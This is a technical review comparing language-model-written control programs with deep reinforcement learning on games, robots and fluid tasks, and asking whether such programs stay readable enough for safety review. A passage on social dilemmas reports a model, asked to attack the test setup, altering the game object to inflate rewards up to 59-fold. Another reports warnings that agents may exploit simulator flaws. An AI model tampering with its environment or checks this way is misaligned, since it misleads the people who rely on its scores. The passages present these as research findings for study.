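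Weng then ran the same process on the standard set of 57 Atari games, with no human help during the runs. Each game had three runs with screen images as input and three with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The instructions banned training neural networks and reading the game's source code, and limited each run to 20 million frames.

Scores in different games aren't comparable, so researchers use a *human-normalized score*:

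$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{score of random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{score of random play}}$$

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. The usual summary is the median over all games, because a few games would dominate the mean. A perfect game of Breakout, for example, scores about 28 times as much as the human player.

| Policy | Median near 1 million steps | Median near 10 million steps |
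|---|---|---|
| Code, screen input | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Code, memory input | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO (OpenAI Baselines) | lower than either program | 0.88 |
| PPO (CleanRL) | lower than either program | 0.92 |

The programs' later figures are from 9.7 million steps. The code improved faster at the start, but PPO caught up and finished slightly ahead. Memory input gave worse results than screen input, even though the memory contains exact positions. A likely reason is that an agent can recognise a ball on the screen by its colour, but nothing in memory labels which byte represents what.

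A step may not cover the same amount of play for the agents' programs as for PPO. The programs could choose a new action on every frame, whereas PPO implementations normally repeat each action for four frames. Ten million PPO steps would then be 40 million frames, but the programs would have finer control.

The return gap also varies widely between games, so a median of about 0.1 doesn't mean that a program can replace the network in a given game. Code and PPO both played far better than the human reference in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. Code did relatively well in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up 'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

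Montezuma's Revenge was the hardest case. The player has to cross rooms full of traps and fetch keys, and most actions earn no points. An earlier search brought the character closer to the first key but scored 0. In the batch, one run scored 400 points with a program that plays back a fixed route of 86 moves over 1,769 steps and hardly reacts to what happens. Weng presents it as a boundary case and suggests that such games need programs that can store partial routes, recover from mistakes and search ahead.

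Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 342 runs, but other groups have tried similar methods on a few of the same games, with similarly mixed results.

### Smaller Atari studies

*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 20 rounds of revision. It compared the resulting programs with published scores for PPO and DQN. Training times are in brackets.

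| Game | Program | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) |

The program beats PPO on two games and DQN on two. Its time advantage is less certain, because the networks trained on only eight copies of the game at once. The paper notes that a faster deep RL setup with 32 copies reaches about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes, beating the program's score in about a third of the time.

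*Code to Control*, the source of the Pong rule near the start of this report, has Claude Haiku 4.5 write a controller for each of six games and rewrite it after every episode, for 20 episodes. The programs outscored PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six games. Compared with PPO trained for 20 million steps, they scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby but lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. On most games, the program needed fewer than 60,000 steps.

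Scores fluctuated during the search. Of the 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in their run, and 28% scored at least a quarter lower than the episode just before. All the programs ran without crashing, so the lower scores came from working code that played worse. The best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. Keeping a copy of it is essential, because the model always revises its latest program, even if an earlier one was better.

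The same study tested programs written for Flappy Bird, where the player flaps to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. The three best programs still played well, without any changes, under stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. Refitting only the numbers in the programs fixed some of the failures under other changes, but not the one caused by reversing gravity, which needs a different program. The study compared the programs with PPO only on the original game, so these tests don't establish that programs handle such changes better than networks.

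### Walking robots

For Ant, Weng's agent began with a rhythm that moves the four legs in turn, and scored 2,292. Steering corrections and a better-shaped rhythm raised this to 3,162. The larger gain came from planning while the robot walks. At every time step, the program makes dozens of small random changes to the coming movements, simulates each one in its own MuJoCo model of the robot, and carries out the first movement of the best plan. The final program averaged 6,006 over five episodes. A HalfCheetah program that also combines a gait with planning averaged 11,837.

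These are good returns, but a program that plans in this way has an accurate simulator of its own body, which PPO and SAC policies normally don't. The gait without planning is the fairer match for such a network, and its best return was 3,162. The simulator also does a lot of work that the step count leaves out. One version tried 48 plans of eight steps each, which is

$$48 \times 8 \times 1{,}000 = 384{,}000$$

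simulated steps in an episode of 1,000. The log gives 106,300 steps for the entire development of the Ant program, so it can't include them.

Planning also complicates the safety proposal. The program's text shows how it compares plans, but a reader can't tell which movement it will choose without running the simulation. Any proof about the robot's behaviour would also have to cover the simulator and the random choice of candidate plans. For a physical robot, the proof would also depend on how closely the simulator matched the real body.

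*Code to Control* avoids planning. For these robots, Claude Opus 4.8 writes 14 short formulas, such as "forward speed" or "the sum of the back-leg joint angles", some of which depend on the time. A random search then fits a weight for each formula and motor:

$$\text{torques} = W\,\phi(\text{observation}, \text{time})$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of 14 values and $W$ is the table of weights. The program clips each torque to the allowed range. HalfCheetah has six motors, so its controller has 84 weights. Humanoid needs 238, compared with 6,409 parameters in a full linear controller.

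The next table compares both sets of results with Qiu and Zhu's if-then-else programs and the neural policies from their study. The versions of the robots may differ, so only large differences in results are meaningful.

| Task | 14 formulas | Gait with planning | If-then-else program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 11,837 | 10,773 | 14,627 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 6,006 | 5,680 | 5,786 |
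| Hopper | 1,155 | – | 3,535 | 3,634 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | – | 5,178 | 4,752 |
| Humanoid | 473 | – | 5,737 | 5,521 |
| Swimmer | 321 | – | 340 | 335 |

The 14-formula controllers earn nearly the same return as the network on Swimmer and 68 to 91% less on the other five robots. Some of the robots barely move. Humanoid ends 0.44 metres behind its starting point. It earns 512 points for staying upright, at 5 per step, which means it falls after about 100 of the 1,000 possible steps. Hopper and Walker2d stay up but travel only 1.5 and 3.1 metres, and most of their return comes from not falling. HalfCheetah, which gets no points for staying upright, runs 213 metres.

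*Code to Control* has no comparison of its own with a network that learns by trial and error on these robots. Its only deep RL baseline is CQL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data and scored −1.3 on HalfCheetah. The programs beat CQL on all ten tasks, but this is weak evidence about the return gap. The paper uses the same random search that made purely linear policies competitive with deep RL in 2018, so the programs' low returns probably come from the limit of 14 formulas or from a search that was too short.

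### Flow control with an equal number of steps

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. Their 13 tasks involve steering simulated fluids, for example by using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The agents and the networks had the same sensors, actions, rewards and total number of simulation steps, counting steps from trials that an agent abandoned early. The agents' programs beat the best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three.

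In one task, a thin film of liquid flows down a surface and five jets have to keep it smooth. The main agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found this rule for each jet:

```
shape  = average flow − 0.58·slope + 0.92·curvature − 0.23·last reading
action = 0.026 − 0.35·(shape 11 steps ago)·0.95^(number of the jet)
output = 16% of the new action + 84% of the previous output
```

The first three quantities describe the wave just upstream of the jet. The wave takes time to travel from the sensors to the jet, so the rule waits 11 steps before acting on it. The full version also limits actions to a fixed range and ignores very small ones. An engineer can check the delay against the wave's speed, but the exact weights have no such explanation.

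The program's structure also worked on a version of the task with ten jets. The agent changed the delay from 11 to 8, the gain from 0.35 to 0.28, and two other constants. After about 500 episodes of tuning, the program outperformed the best network. Other transfers needed more work. An unchanged controller for the flow around a cylinder scored −0.62 in a faster flow, and further search raised the score to 0.24.

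On the original cylinder task, the program scored −0.12 and SAC scored about 0. Extending the test from 80 steps to 400 made PPO's controller unstable, while the program and SAC remained stable. When Garnier and colleagues gave the agent measurements from the whole flow, its best program's score fell to −0.33. Extra inputs can't make the best possible program worse, so the decline is due to the search.

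Scores depended heavily on which language model wrote the code. Across the seven smaller tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. All four had the same tasks, instructions and number of steps, so the lower scores partly reflect how well each model searches. A return gap measured with one model may therefore shrink when a later model writes the code.

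The study bans agents from changing the simulator or the reward, reading hidden variables, or copying the environment to look ahead. It checks the source code of each program before running it. Garnier and colleagues warn that without such rules an agent may exploit flaws in the simulator instead of learning to control the flow. The planning programs for Ant and HalfCheetah would probably break the rule against looking ahead.

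### Objects and hints supplied by people

*Code to Control* and Kuang and colleagues both use OCAtari, software that turns each Atari image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. A fair comparison for a program given this list would be a network trained on the same list, not one trained on images. In the screen-input half of the 342 runs, the agents had to write their own object detectors, so the median of 0.81 doesn't depend on being given such a list.

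The instructions can also contain part of the solution. For Breakout, Kuang's group described what each row of bricks is worth and suggested making a tunnel through the wall. They also wrote feedback for different scores, such as advice to improve the paddle's position. In Pong, the program's best score was 21 with this feedback and full-game results, but 7 with only the reward from short stretches of play. The group did not give the position of Breakout's right-hand wall, but the model inferred it from the ball's bounces.

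*Code to Control* gives the model general instructions, which include a warning that a policy will react too late if it acts on where objects are instead of where they are going. In one run on Pong, the score rose from −8 to +18 when the model made the paddle aim for the ball's future position and halved the tolerance around the target. The model chose the details of these changes, but the idea of acting on future positions came from its instructions.

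### Selected scores and repeatable games

The 342 runs show how much selection can matter. With the better type of input for each game, the programs' final median was 0.83, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two PPO implementations. Counting only the best run for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, an increase of 0.35 that comes entirely from selecting runs after seeing their results. Weng gives no matching figure for PPO's best runs.

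A developer may legitimately run six searches and deploy the best program. But the score that picked the program will tend to be too high, so it needs a new test. Suppose a policy averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 30, and nothing about it changes over 20 episodes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will average about

$$100 + 1.87 \times 30 \approx 156$$

For its Atari scores, *Code to Control* takes the best episode from each of three runs and reports the median. If the PPO scores were calculated the same way, luck raises both sets of scores, and its effect on the gap between them is hard to judge. Neither score would then be the average return a user should expect.

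*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reduces this problem by testing the programs separately and hiding the results from the agent. However, its agents can read the environment's source code, an advantage that ordinary deep RL can't use.

Many Atari experiments have less random variation because the games are nearly deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start lead to the same result. Researchers can prevent this with *sticky actions*, where the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, usually with a probability of 25%. Weng and Kuang's group both set that probability to zero. PPO baselines often run without sticky actions too, so the programs and baselines may be tested under the same rule. But running without them particularly helps programs that can store a fixed sequence of moves.

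The 86-move route in Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest example. If every move begins with a change of action, the chance that sticky actions delay none of them is

$$0.75^{86} \approx 2 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about 1 in 50 billion. A delay of one frame wouldn't always matter, so the route might succeed more often than that, but it has no way to recover when a delay does matter. The Breakout program is less fragile because it looks at the ball on every step. Its perfect scores still don't establish how well constants such as 12 pixels and 1,024 steps would work in a less predictable version of the game.

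### Benchmarks the model has read about

Part of the programs' early lead over PPO comes from what the language model learned in training, which the step count doesn't include. People have written about Pong and Breakout for decades, and language models are trained on much of that text. Forbidding the model to open the game's source code doesn't remove this knowledge. PPO starts with random weights and has to learn from play that balls bounce.

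A model can sometimes recall a complete policy. Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, includes a hand-written controller for LunarLander. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write the weights of a small LunarLander network without testing them. Claude named the Gymnasium controller and copied its logic. The resulting networks chose the same action as the controller in 88 to 95% of the situations they encountered.

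*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to evolve a 59-line LunarLander program that landed successfully in 70% of episodes and averaged 144 points. PPO with default settings succeeded in 60% and averaged 214. The study usually tested programs on ten episodes, and if that was true here, the program landed only once more than PPO. The public hand-written controller averages 257 points, more than either. GPT-4o evidently didn't reproduce it, so a model doesn't always use a solution that could have been in its training data.

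Less famous tasks are a better test of whether models can write good policies without copying a known solution. The larger flow-control tasks come from FluidGym, which appeared in 2026, so there was little time for anyone to publish solutions that the models could learn. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) used 12 games from a student programming competition at Tsinghua University. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that beat every archived human program in six of them. Agents took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules but in only one of the six with the longest. Agents can evidently write good policies without a well-known solution to copy, though these results compare them with human programmers and not with deep RL.

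### The model's own computing costs

The claim that programs learn from fewer steps is well supported, but a step in a simulated Atari game takes almost no compute. The language model uses most of its compute to read logs and write code, and Weng says that the Atari comparison does not count this compute. *Code Evolution for Control* likewise notes that its 200 calls to GPT-4o cost money, while PPO's million steps needed only a local graphics card.

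The flow-control study is unusual in reporting its costs. Codex cost an average of $11.90 per task. On the liquid-film task it cost $13.95 and processed about 21 million tokens (pieces of text), nearly all of them earlier material that it was rereading. At a similar price per run, the 342 Atari runs would cost about $4,000, although they used a different model and may have been longer or shorter. These figures exclude the cost of training the language model.

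The alignment tax depends more on the price per policy than on the number of steps. Twelve dollars adds little to the cost of developing a controller, and the agent doesn't need a neural teacher. Where each step is expensive, as in a detailed fluid simulation or on a physical robot, learning from fewer steps could make the program cheaper. In Atari, a developer who only wants a high score can often train a network in a few hours on one machine, so the reason to pay for a program would be that people can check it.

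## Programs against opponents in strategy games

Unlike Breakout and HalfCheetah, strategy games have an opponent that tries to make the agent fail, so the agent's return depends on the opponent's policy as well as its own. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, that return can change when the opponent changes, even if the agent's own policy stays the same.

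Researchers therefore report win rates. If $p(\pi, \mu_i)$ is the share of games that policy $\pi$ wins against opponent $\mu_i$, with a draw counted as half a win, then its win rate against a pool of $n$ opponents is

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\pi, \mu_i)$$

A win rate of 72% means little without the list of opponents. A policy can also have a high average win rate while losing every game to one opponent.

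Opponents can also study a fixed policy. The four-line Pong rule ignores bounces, so an opponent who has read it knows to bounce the ball off a wall close to the paddle. A neural policy can have equally bad weaknesses, but an opponent usually has to find them by playing. Readable code therefore has a disadvantage in competitive games that it doesn't have in MuJoCo.

Readable code helps in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely if each cooperates when it can prove that the other will.

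### Scripts and networks in MicroRTS

Most of the direct evidence comes from MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Each player's workers gather resources for making buildings and soldiers, and the aim is to destroy the other side. In the main competition, both players see the whole map and nothing is random. A player has 100 milliseconds per turn to give orders to all its units.

People have written many programs, or *scripts*, for this game. LightRush, which won in 2017, does roughly this:

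```
base:         train a worker if there isn't one
worker:       build a barracks when resources allow, otherwise gather
barracks:     keep training light soldiers
light soldier: attack the nearest enemy
```

*InnateCoder* synthesizes scripts by search, reusing pieces of programs written by a language model. On one 16×16 map, its scripts won over 70% of their matches against PPO networks. Both methods used 300 million game steps for training. This took about three days with a graphics card for the networks and under 36 hours on a single processor for the program search. The best of the 15 networks won five matches and lost five. The scripts could also play from either starting position, while each network had learned to play from only one.

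The networks may have been weak opponents, though. They came from software that Huang, Ontañón and colleagues released with *Gym-μRTS* (2021). Goodfriend later found a bug in the software's self-play training, in which a network learns by playing itself (*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, 2024). When the network played second, the software counted neutral resources as the opponent's. If the *InnateCoder* comparison used the faulty version, some of the scripts' advantage comes from the bug.

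### Who won the competition

Scripts won most of the early competitions. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) lists LightRush as a winner, followed by Tiamat in 2018, which plans by searching through possible moves, and the hand-written CoacAI in 2020. Another script, Mayari, won in 2021. In 2023, Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first deep RL agent to win. It uses one of seven networks on any given map, and training all seven took 70 GPU-days.

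Ten programs, one of them synthesized, and one deep RL agent competed that year. The organisers also added reference players that could not win the title, including Mayari and 2L. 2L is a set of scripts synthesized by the method in Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues' *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023). Two of the reference players had higher win rates than the official winner. The table gives win rates in per cent on the eight maps that decided the title, averaged over both starting positions. ObiBotKenobi came second among the entrants, and WorkerRush is a simple script that attacks with its workers.

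| Player | RAISocketAI | Mayari | 2L | ObiBotKenobi | LightRush | WorkerRush | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI (network) | – | 65 | 60 | 51 | 68 | 79 | 72 |
| Mayari (hand-written) | 35 | – | 51 | 67 | 94 | 81 | 82 |
| 2L (synthesized) | 40 | 49 | – | 61 | 75 | 88 | 76 |

If the pool contained only these three players, RAISocketAI would come first and Mayari last. In the full pool the order is reversed, because the scripts beat weak opponents more reliably. The same matches can therefore be used to argue that networks are ahead of programs or behind them.

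RAISocketAI probably lost some games because the servers were slow. The organisers ran the games on one 8×8 map in five batches. RAISocketAI won nearly every game in three batches and lost nearly every game in the other two. A script needs little computing time, which is an advantage when a player has a tenth of a second to act and no graphics card.

Map size mattered even more. RAISocketAI won every game against Mayari and 2L on a 16×16 map and none on the largest map, where games can last thousands of steps. It also lost every game on the largest map to LightRush, CoacAI and Mayari in Goodfriend's own tests, which had no such time pressure. Its network for large maps was smaller and had less training, so these results don't clearly show how well networks can play long games.

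Goodfriend then trained a network to imitate a script, Mayari, which is the opposite of distilling a network into a program. The network won 40% of its games against Mayari on the largest map, but further deep RL training reduced its win rate to 5%.

TMA (Tactical Manager AI), apparently another bot without a neural policy, won the title in 2024. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) still ranks RAISocketAI above TMA in its own pool of 13 opponents. None of the winners named here is a synthesized script, although 2L's result in 2023 suggests that one could compete for the title.

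### Training against a known opponent

MicroRTS also shows how much a player gains by practising against a particular script. Goodfriend's main network won 20% of its games against CoacAI before training against it. After more training, with half of its games against CoacAI or Mayari, it won about 90% against each script, neither of which could adapt.

Networks have the same weakness. The best neural agent in *Gym-μRTS* beat every bot in its pool on one map, but it had the most trouble with Droplet, a bot that attacks early with workers and destroys the agent's first barracks. The agent would then keep trying to build another barracks until it ran out of resources.

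Leenders and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO network against a pool that included TMA, Mayari and CoacAI. On one of its training maps, it beat each of the three in at least 98% of decisive games. It won 55% against ObiBotKenobi and 1% against RAISocketAI, neither of which it had met in training. These results come from one training run, but they show that a network can beat strong scripts almost every time and still lose to other opponents.

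Their second network converts readable commands, such as "grow the economy" or "build heavy units", into moves for each unit. It won 97% of games against ObiBotKenobi and 34% against RAISocketAI. The best command depends on the opponent. Against CoacAI, the network won all eight games when told to build light units, but lost all eight from the same position when told to build heavy ones.

Some of the commands had no effect. The network met the formal test for "offense" in 79% of cases during training, but the command did not make its army advance. The network passed because the researchers mostly gave the command in situations where the army would have met the condition anyway. They recommend comparing two commands from the same position to see whether the behaviour changes. A developer who puts a readable program in charge of a network would need a similar check, since the word "offense"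 in the program doesn't show how the network responds to it.

### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a much longer game, in which a character explores a randomly generated dungeon and a single death ends the attempt. A good game can take tens of thousands of steps. The NetHack Challenge, held in 2021 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, ranked agents that relied on neural networks separately from symbolic agents, which used none. The symbolic agents beat the neural ones by a wide margin. AutoAscend, a large Python program, won overall, but no agent came close to finishing the game.

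A team of people wrote AutoAscend using extensive knowledge of NetHack. Its win shows that a program can express a better policy than the networks of 2021 had learned, so the representation gap for Python was negative. The win is not evidence that an automated search could have found such a program.

Neural agents have improved since, partly by copying AutoAscend. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues took a network trained to imitate AutoAscend's games and trained it further with deep RL. It averaged more than 10,000 points with one type of character, about twice the previous best for a neural agent. Because the result covers only that character type, it doesn't reverse the 2021 ranking. It also predates the coding agents that now write policies for Atari.

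### Programs that model the game

A language model can also write code that predicts what will happen and leave the choice of move to a planner. Such code is called a *code world model*. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the two kinds of program would look roughly like this:

```
policy(board):
    if I can complete a row: do it
    else if the opponent can: block it
    else: take the centre, a corner or a side

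world model(board, move):
    put the current player's mark on that square
    check for three in a row
    switch players
```

A program that serves as a policy chooses a move itself, while one that serves as a model of the game only contains the rules and needs a planner to choose moves. One such planner is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which uses the model to simulate many possible continuations and spends more time on the moves that have gone well.

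Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, describes how a language model writes such a model:

1. It receives the rules in plain English and records of some games, and writes a Python function that predicts the next state.
2. Each recorded move becomes a test of whether the function predicts what happened.
3. The failed tests go back to the language model with a description of the error, and it revises the code.
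4. During a game, tree search uses the best version to choose moves.

Hidden cards make this much harder, since the code must also infer what the player can't see. Murphy reports that gin rummy was too difficult even when the training records showed every card. When the records omitted the hidden cards, getting the code right took hundreds of attempts.

A model can also pass simple tests and still be wrong. Suppose the real game uses a four-sided die and the code assumes six sides. Every roll in the records is possible under the code, so a test that asks only whether the roll could have happened finds no fault. The probabilities do reveal it. After ten rolls, the correct model gives the observed sequence a probability

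$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/6}\right)^{10} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

times higher than the faulty one does.

Murphy argues that a fixed program is a poor policy for games with several players, because opponents vary and good play requires working out a strategy during the game. The MicroRTS results count somewhat against this, since 2L and Mayari were very competitive without planning. But the 100-millisecond limit in MicroRTS leaves little time to search, and planning may well help more in slower board games. Murphy's tests compared the planner with Gemini choosing moves directly, with tree search using the true rules, and with random play, so they don't show whether the planner beats a good code policy.

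The difference matters a lot for the safety proposal. A person can check a world model against the rulebook, and could even prove that it never allows an illegal move. But they can't tell from reading the code which move the planner will choose, as with the walking robots that planned in MuJoCo.

Murphy's group also used code as a *harness*, a filter that checks a language model's proposed move before it is played. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed legal chess moves 84% of the time. With the harness, every move was legal, in chess and in all 145 games tested, and Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. The readable code rules out illegal moves, but a neural network still supplies the strategy.

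In single-player games, the researchers put the whole policy into code. This code averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The code cost almost nothing to run, while the researchers spent $640 running GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning.

### Tournaments of model-written programs

Yang and colleagues used a student competition to pit programs written by coding agents against programs written by people. The human programs came from an archive, so their authors couldn't study the new entries and respond to them. A live competition with several rounds would be a harder test of whether a readable program stays strong once rival programmers have seen it.

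The scoring rule also affects which program looks best. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2026 capture-the-flag contest in which entrants submit Python code for a team of three simulated boats. The contest ranks programs by total captures instead of wins. A program that wins five games 5–0 and loses five 0–1 has 25 captures, so it ranks above one that wins all ten games 1–0 and has only 10.

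### Policies for social dilemmas

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write policies for games in which selfish play hurts the group. In Cleanup, ten agents collect apples, which grow only while a river stays clean. An agent loses 1 point when it cleans the river, but everyone benefits. All ten agents run the same program, and the language model revises it three times after seeing the results.

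The best programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned the group 2.75 points per step, while a Q-learning baseline earned −0.16. The baseline was a simple table-based learner with hand-made features, not a deep RL agent, so this difference isn't a return gap in the sense used elsewhere. The programs also had access to the full game state and a ready-made route finder.

The kind of feedback made a large difference. With only the average reward as feedback, Gemini wrote programs that earned 1.79. A low reward can result from too few agents cleaning or too many, which need opposite corrections. Gallego's other measures distinguish the two cases, because the apples run out early when there are too few cleaners and the rewards become very unequal when there are too many. When Gemini also received those measures, it wrote programs that adjust the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution.

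Every agent ran the same code, so these results don't show how the programs would perform against a selfish opponent running different code. An opponent with access to the cleaning schedule could leave the cleaning to the others and collect apples.

Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the test setup. It found five ways to alter the game object that each policy receives, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and improved the measures of group welfare. These attacks worked even though the setup blocked dangerous operations such as file access. The cheating programs would have looked excellent from their scores alone, but a person reading the code would have a better chance of noticing that a policy was changing the game instead of playing it.

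## Whether policies stay readable as they get stronger

People can only catch a program that tampers with its game, as Claude's did in Gallego's test, if they can follow the code. That gets harder as a coding agent adds rules to raise the return. "Interpretable" can also mean at least four different things:

- A person can read each line and say what it computes.
- A person can predict which action the policy will choose in a given situation. Researchers call this *simulatability*.
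- A person can foresee what the agent will do over a whole episode.
- A person can prove that some property holds in every situation.

A policy can have the first property and lack the others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print this policy for the hill-climbing task Mountain-Car:

```
left  =  0.969·position − 30.830·velocity + 0.575
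coast = −0.205·position + 22.592·velocity − 0.630
right = −0.763·position +  8.237·velocity + 0.054
choose the action with the highest value
```

Each line is a simple sum, but the strategy isn't obvious until someone tries a few numbers. When the car is stationary near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, left scores 0.09 and right scores 0.44, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left at a speed of 0.02, left scores 0.71 and right scores 0.27, so it pushes left. The car mostly pushes the way it is already moving, which builds momentum. The code alone doesn't show whether the car reaches the top, because that depends on the slope and the engine.

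Someone who predicts a policy's individual actions well can still fail to predict a whole episode. If they predict each action with 95% accuracy and their errors are independent, their chance of getting 50 in a row right is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. They also have to predict how the environment responds to each action.

### Three policies side by side

The NDPS acceleration program for TORCS has two branches. Its target engine speed is 0.44 close to the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere. Switching between the branches changes the acceleration command by

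$$3.97 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 5 \times 0.04 \approx 0.16$$

The program also multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79, so a rise of only 0.0033 in one time step cancels the effect of the switch. A reader who focuses on the if-test will therefore overestimate how much the car's position matters. Anyone with a calculator and the last few sensor readings can predict the command exactly. They can also predict that the car won't brake before a bend, since neither sensor measures the road ahead, but they can't tell whether it will get round the bend.

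The HalfCheetah controller from *Code to Control* has 14 formulas, which a language model wrote. Here are three of them, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

```
forward speed:    tanh(speed)
tilt and speed:   tanh(tilt × speed / 0.5)
slow rhythm:      cos(0.15 × time step)
```

The formulas are easy to read, and the rhythm repeats about every 42 steps. But to compute the six torques, the program rescales each formula's value by its running mean and spread, then combines all the values using 84 fitted weights. *Code to Control* reports that the larger weights mostly go to formulas about the robot's current state, and smaller ones go to the rhythms. This summary of the policy is useful, but it isn't enough to predict a torque.

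The forward-speed formula's effect is also less obvious than its name suggests. At the robot's average speed of 4.25 metres per second, tanh(speed) is 0.9996. At 3 metres per second, tanh(speed) is still 0.995, so it hardly changes during a run. Whether the small differences matter depends on the rescaling and the weights, which the formula doesn't show.

The Ant controller in *Learning Beyond Gradients* combines a walking rhythm with planning. Simplified, each time step looks like this:

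```
base = torques from the walking rhythm
best = the rest of the previous plan
for each new candidate:
    candidate = best + small random changes, within a limit
    if candidate scores higher than best in the simulator: best = candidate
action = base + first correction in best
```

Predicting the exact action requires running the simulator, but an approximate prediction is much easier. The code limits each correction, so the final torque stays within that limit of the rhythm's torque. The name of one logged version suggests a limit of 0.12, on a scale where torques run from −1 to 1. But these small corrections, together with a faster gait, nearly doubled the return, so a reader who can predict every torque to within 0.12 still knows very little about how well the robot will walk.

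| Can a person... | TORCS program | HalfCheetah controller | Ant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| read each line? | yes | yes for the formulas, but the weights mean little individually | yes |
| predict an action? | yes, with a calculator | yes, with 84 multiplications and the rescaling | only approximately, without the simulator |
| foresee an episode? | in part | no | no |
| prove a property? | limits on commands and on how fast they change | torque limits, because the code clips them | torque limits and the size of corrections |

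### When rules affect one another

A longer program isn't always harder to follow. Weng uses the term *coupling complexity* for the number of interdependent states, rules, tests and past constraints that someone has to consider when changing a program. A 500-line program with separate modules and good tests may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line program in which every line affects every other can be very fragile.

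Grouping rules into modules reduces the number of interactions to check. If 50 rules can all affect each other, there are 1,225 pairs to check. If the same rules form ten modules of five, and only whole modules affect each other, there are 100 pairs of rules within modules and 45 pairs of modules. Real rules don't divide up so neatly. In Breakout, for example, the rule that aimed the ball off-centre to reach new bricks pulled the paddle away from the ball near the end of the game.

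Weng describes how a new rule in such a program fixes one failure but breaks an older case, and how the rules accumulate until even the agent can't maintain them. In the 342 Atari runs, the agents had instructions to simplify their code after each new best score and to keep the simpler version only if the score didn't drop.

That helps people too, but Weng's definition sets the limit at what a *coding agent* can maintain, and he expects stronger models with longer context to manage more coupling. A safety reviewer needs code that a person can follow, and a program could become too hard for people to follow long before the agent has trouble maintaining it.

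Even short programs can mislead. The Flappy Bird controller in *Code to Control*, which reached the maximum score, has this rule for when a pipe is at a medium distance:

```
if bird is more than 30 below the target: flap
if bird is falling faster than 3 and is below (target − 20): do nothing
do nothing
```

The second test has no effect, because the program does nothing either way. The same thing happens in two other places, so three of the program's four tests of vertical speed are useless. The only one that can matter applies near the top of the screen. A reviewer who skimmed the code would probably think the controller relies on falling speed much more than it does.

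### What researchers have proved

Verma and colleagues used automatic verification tools to prove two kinds of property of their 2018 TORCS programs. The first is smoothness. If the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

The program is short enough to check this by hand. In the worst case, the whole 0.006 comes in the latest step, just as the program switches branches:

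$$(3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) \times 0.006 + 0.16 \approx 0.48$$

The paper also reports a smoothness result for steering, where changes in track position totalling less than 0.006 should alter the steering by less than 0.11. This doesn't fit the printed programs. If the position stays constant and then shifts by 0.005, the last term of the Aalborg steering program alone changes the command by $49.98 \times 0.005 \approx 0.25$. The other printed steering program has nearly the same problem. The property or the constants may be misprinted, but either way people should check a claimed proof against the code that will run.

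The second kind of property is a limit on the commands themselves. As long as engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1, the steering command stays within ±101.08 and acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03. The steering limit is so large because it covers the case where the car jumps from one edge of the track to the other in a single step. Verma and colleagues say these limits are not very useful in TORCS, since the simulator clips commands anyway, but could matter in other environments.

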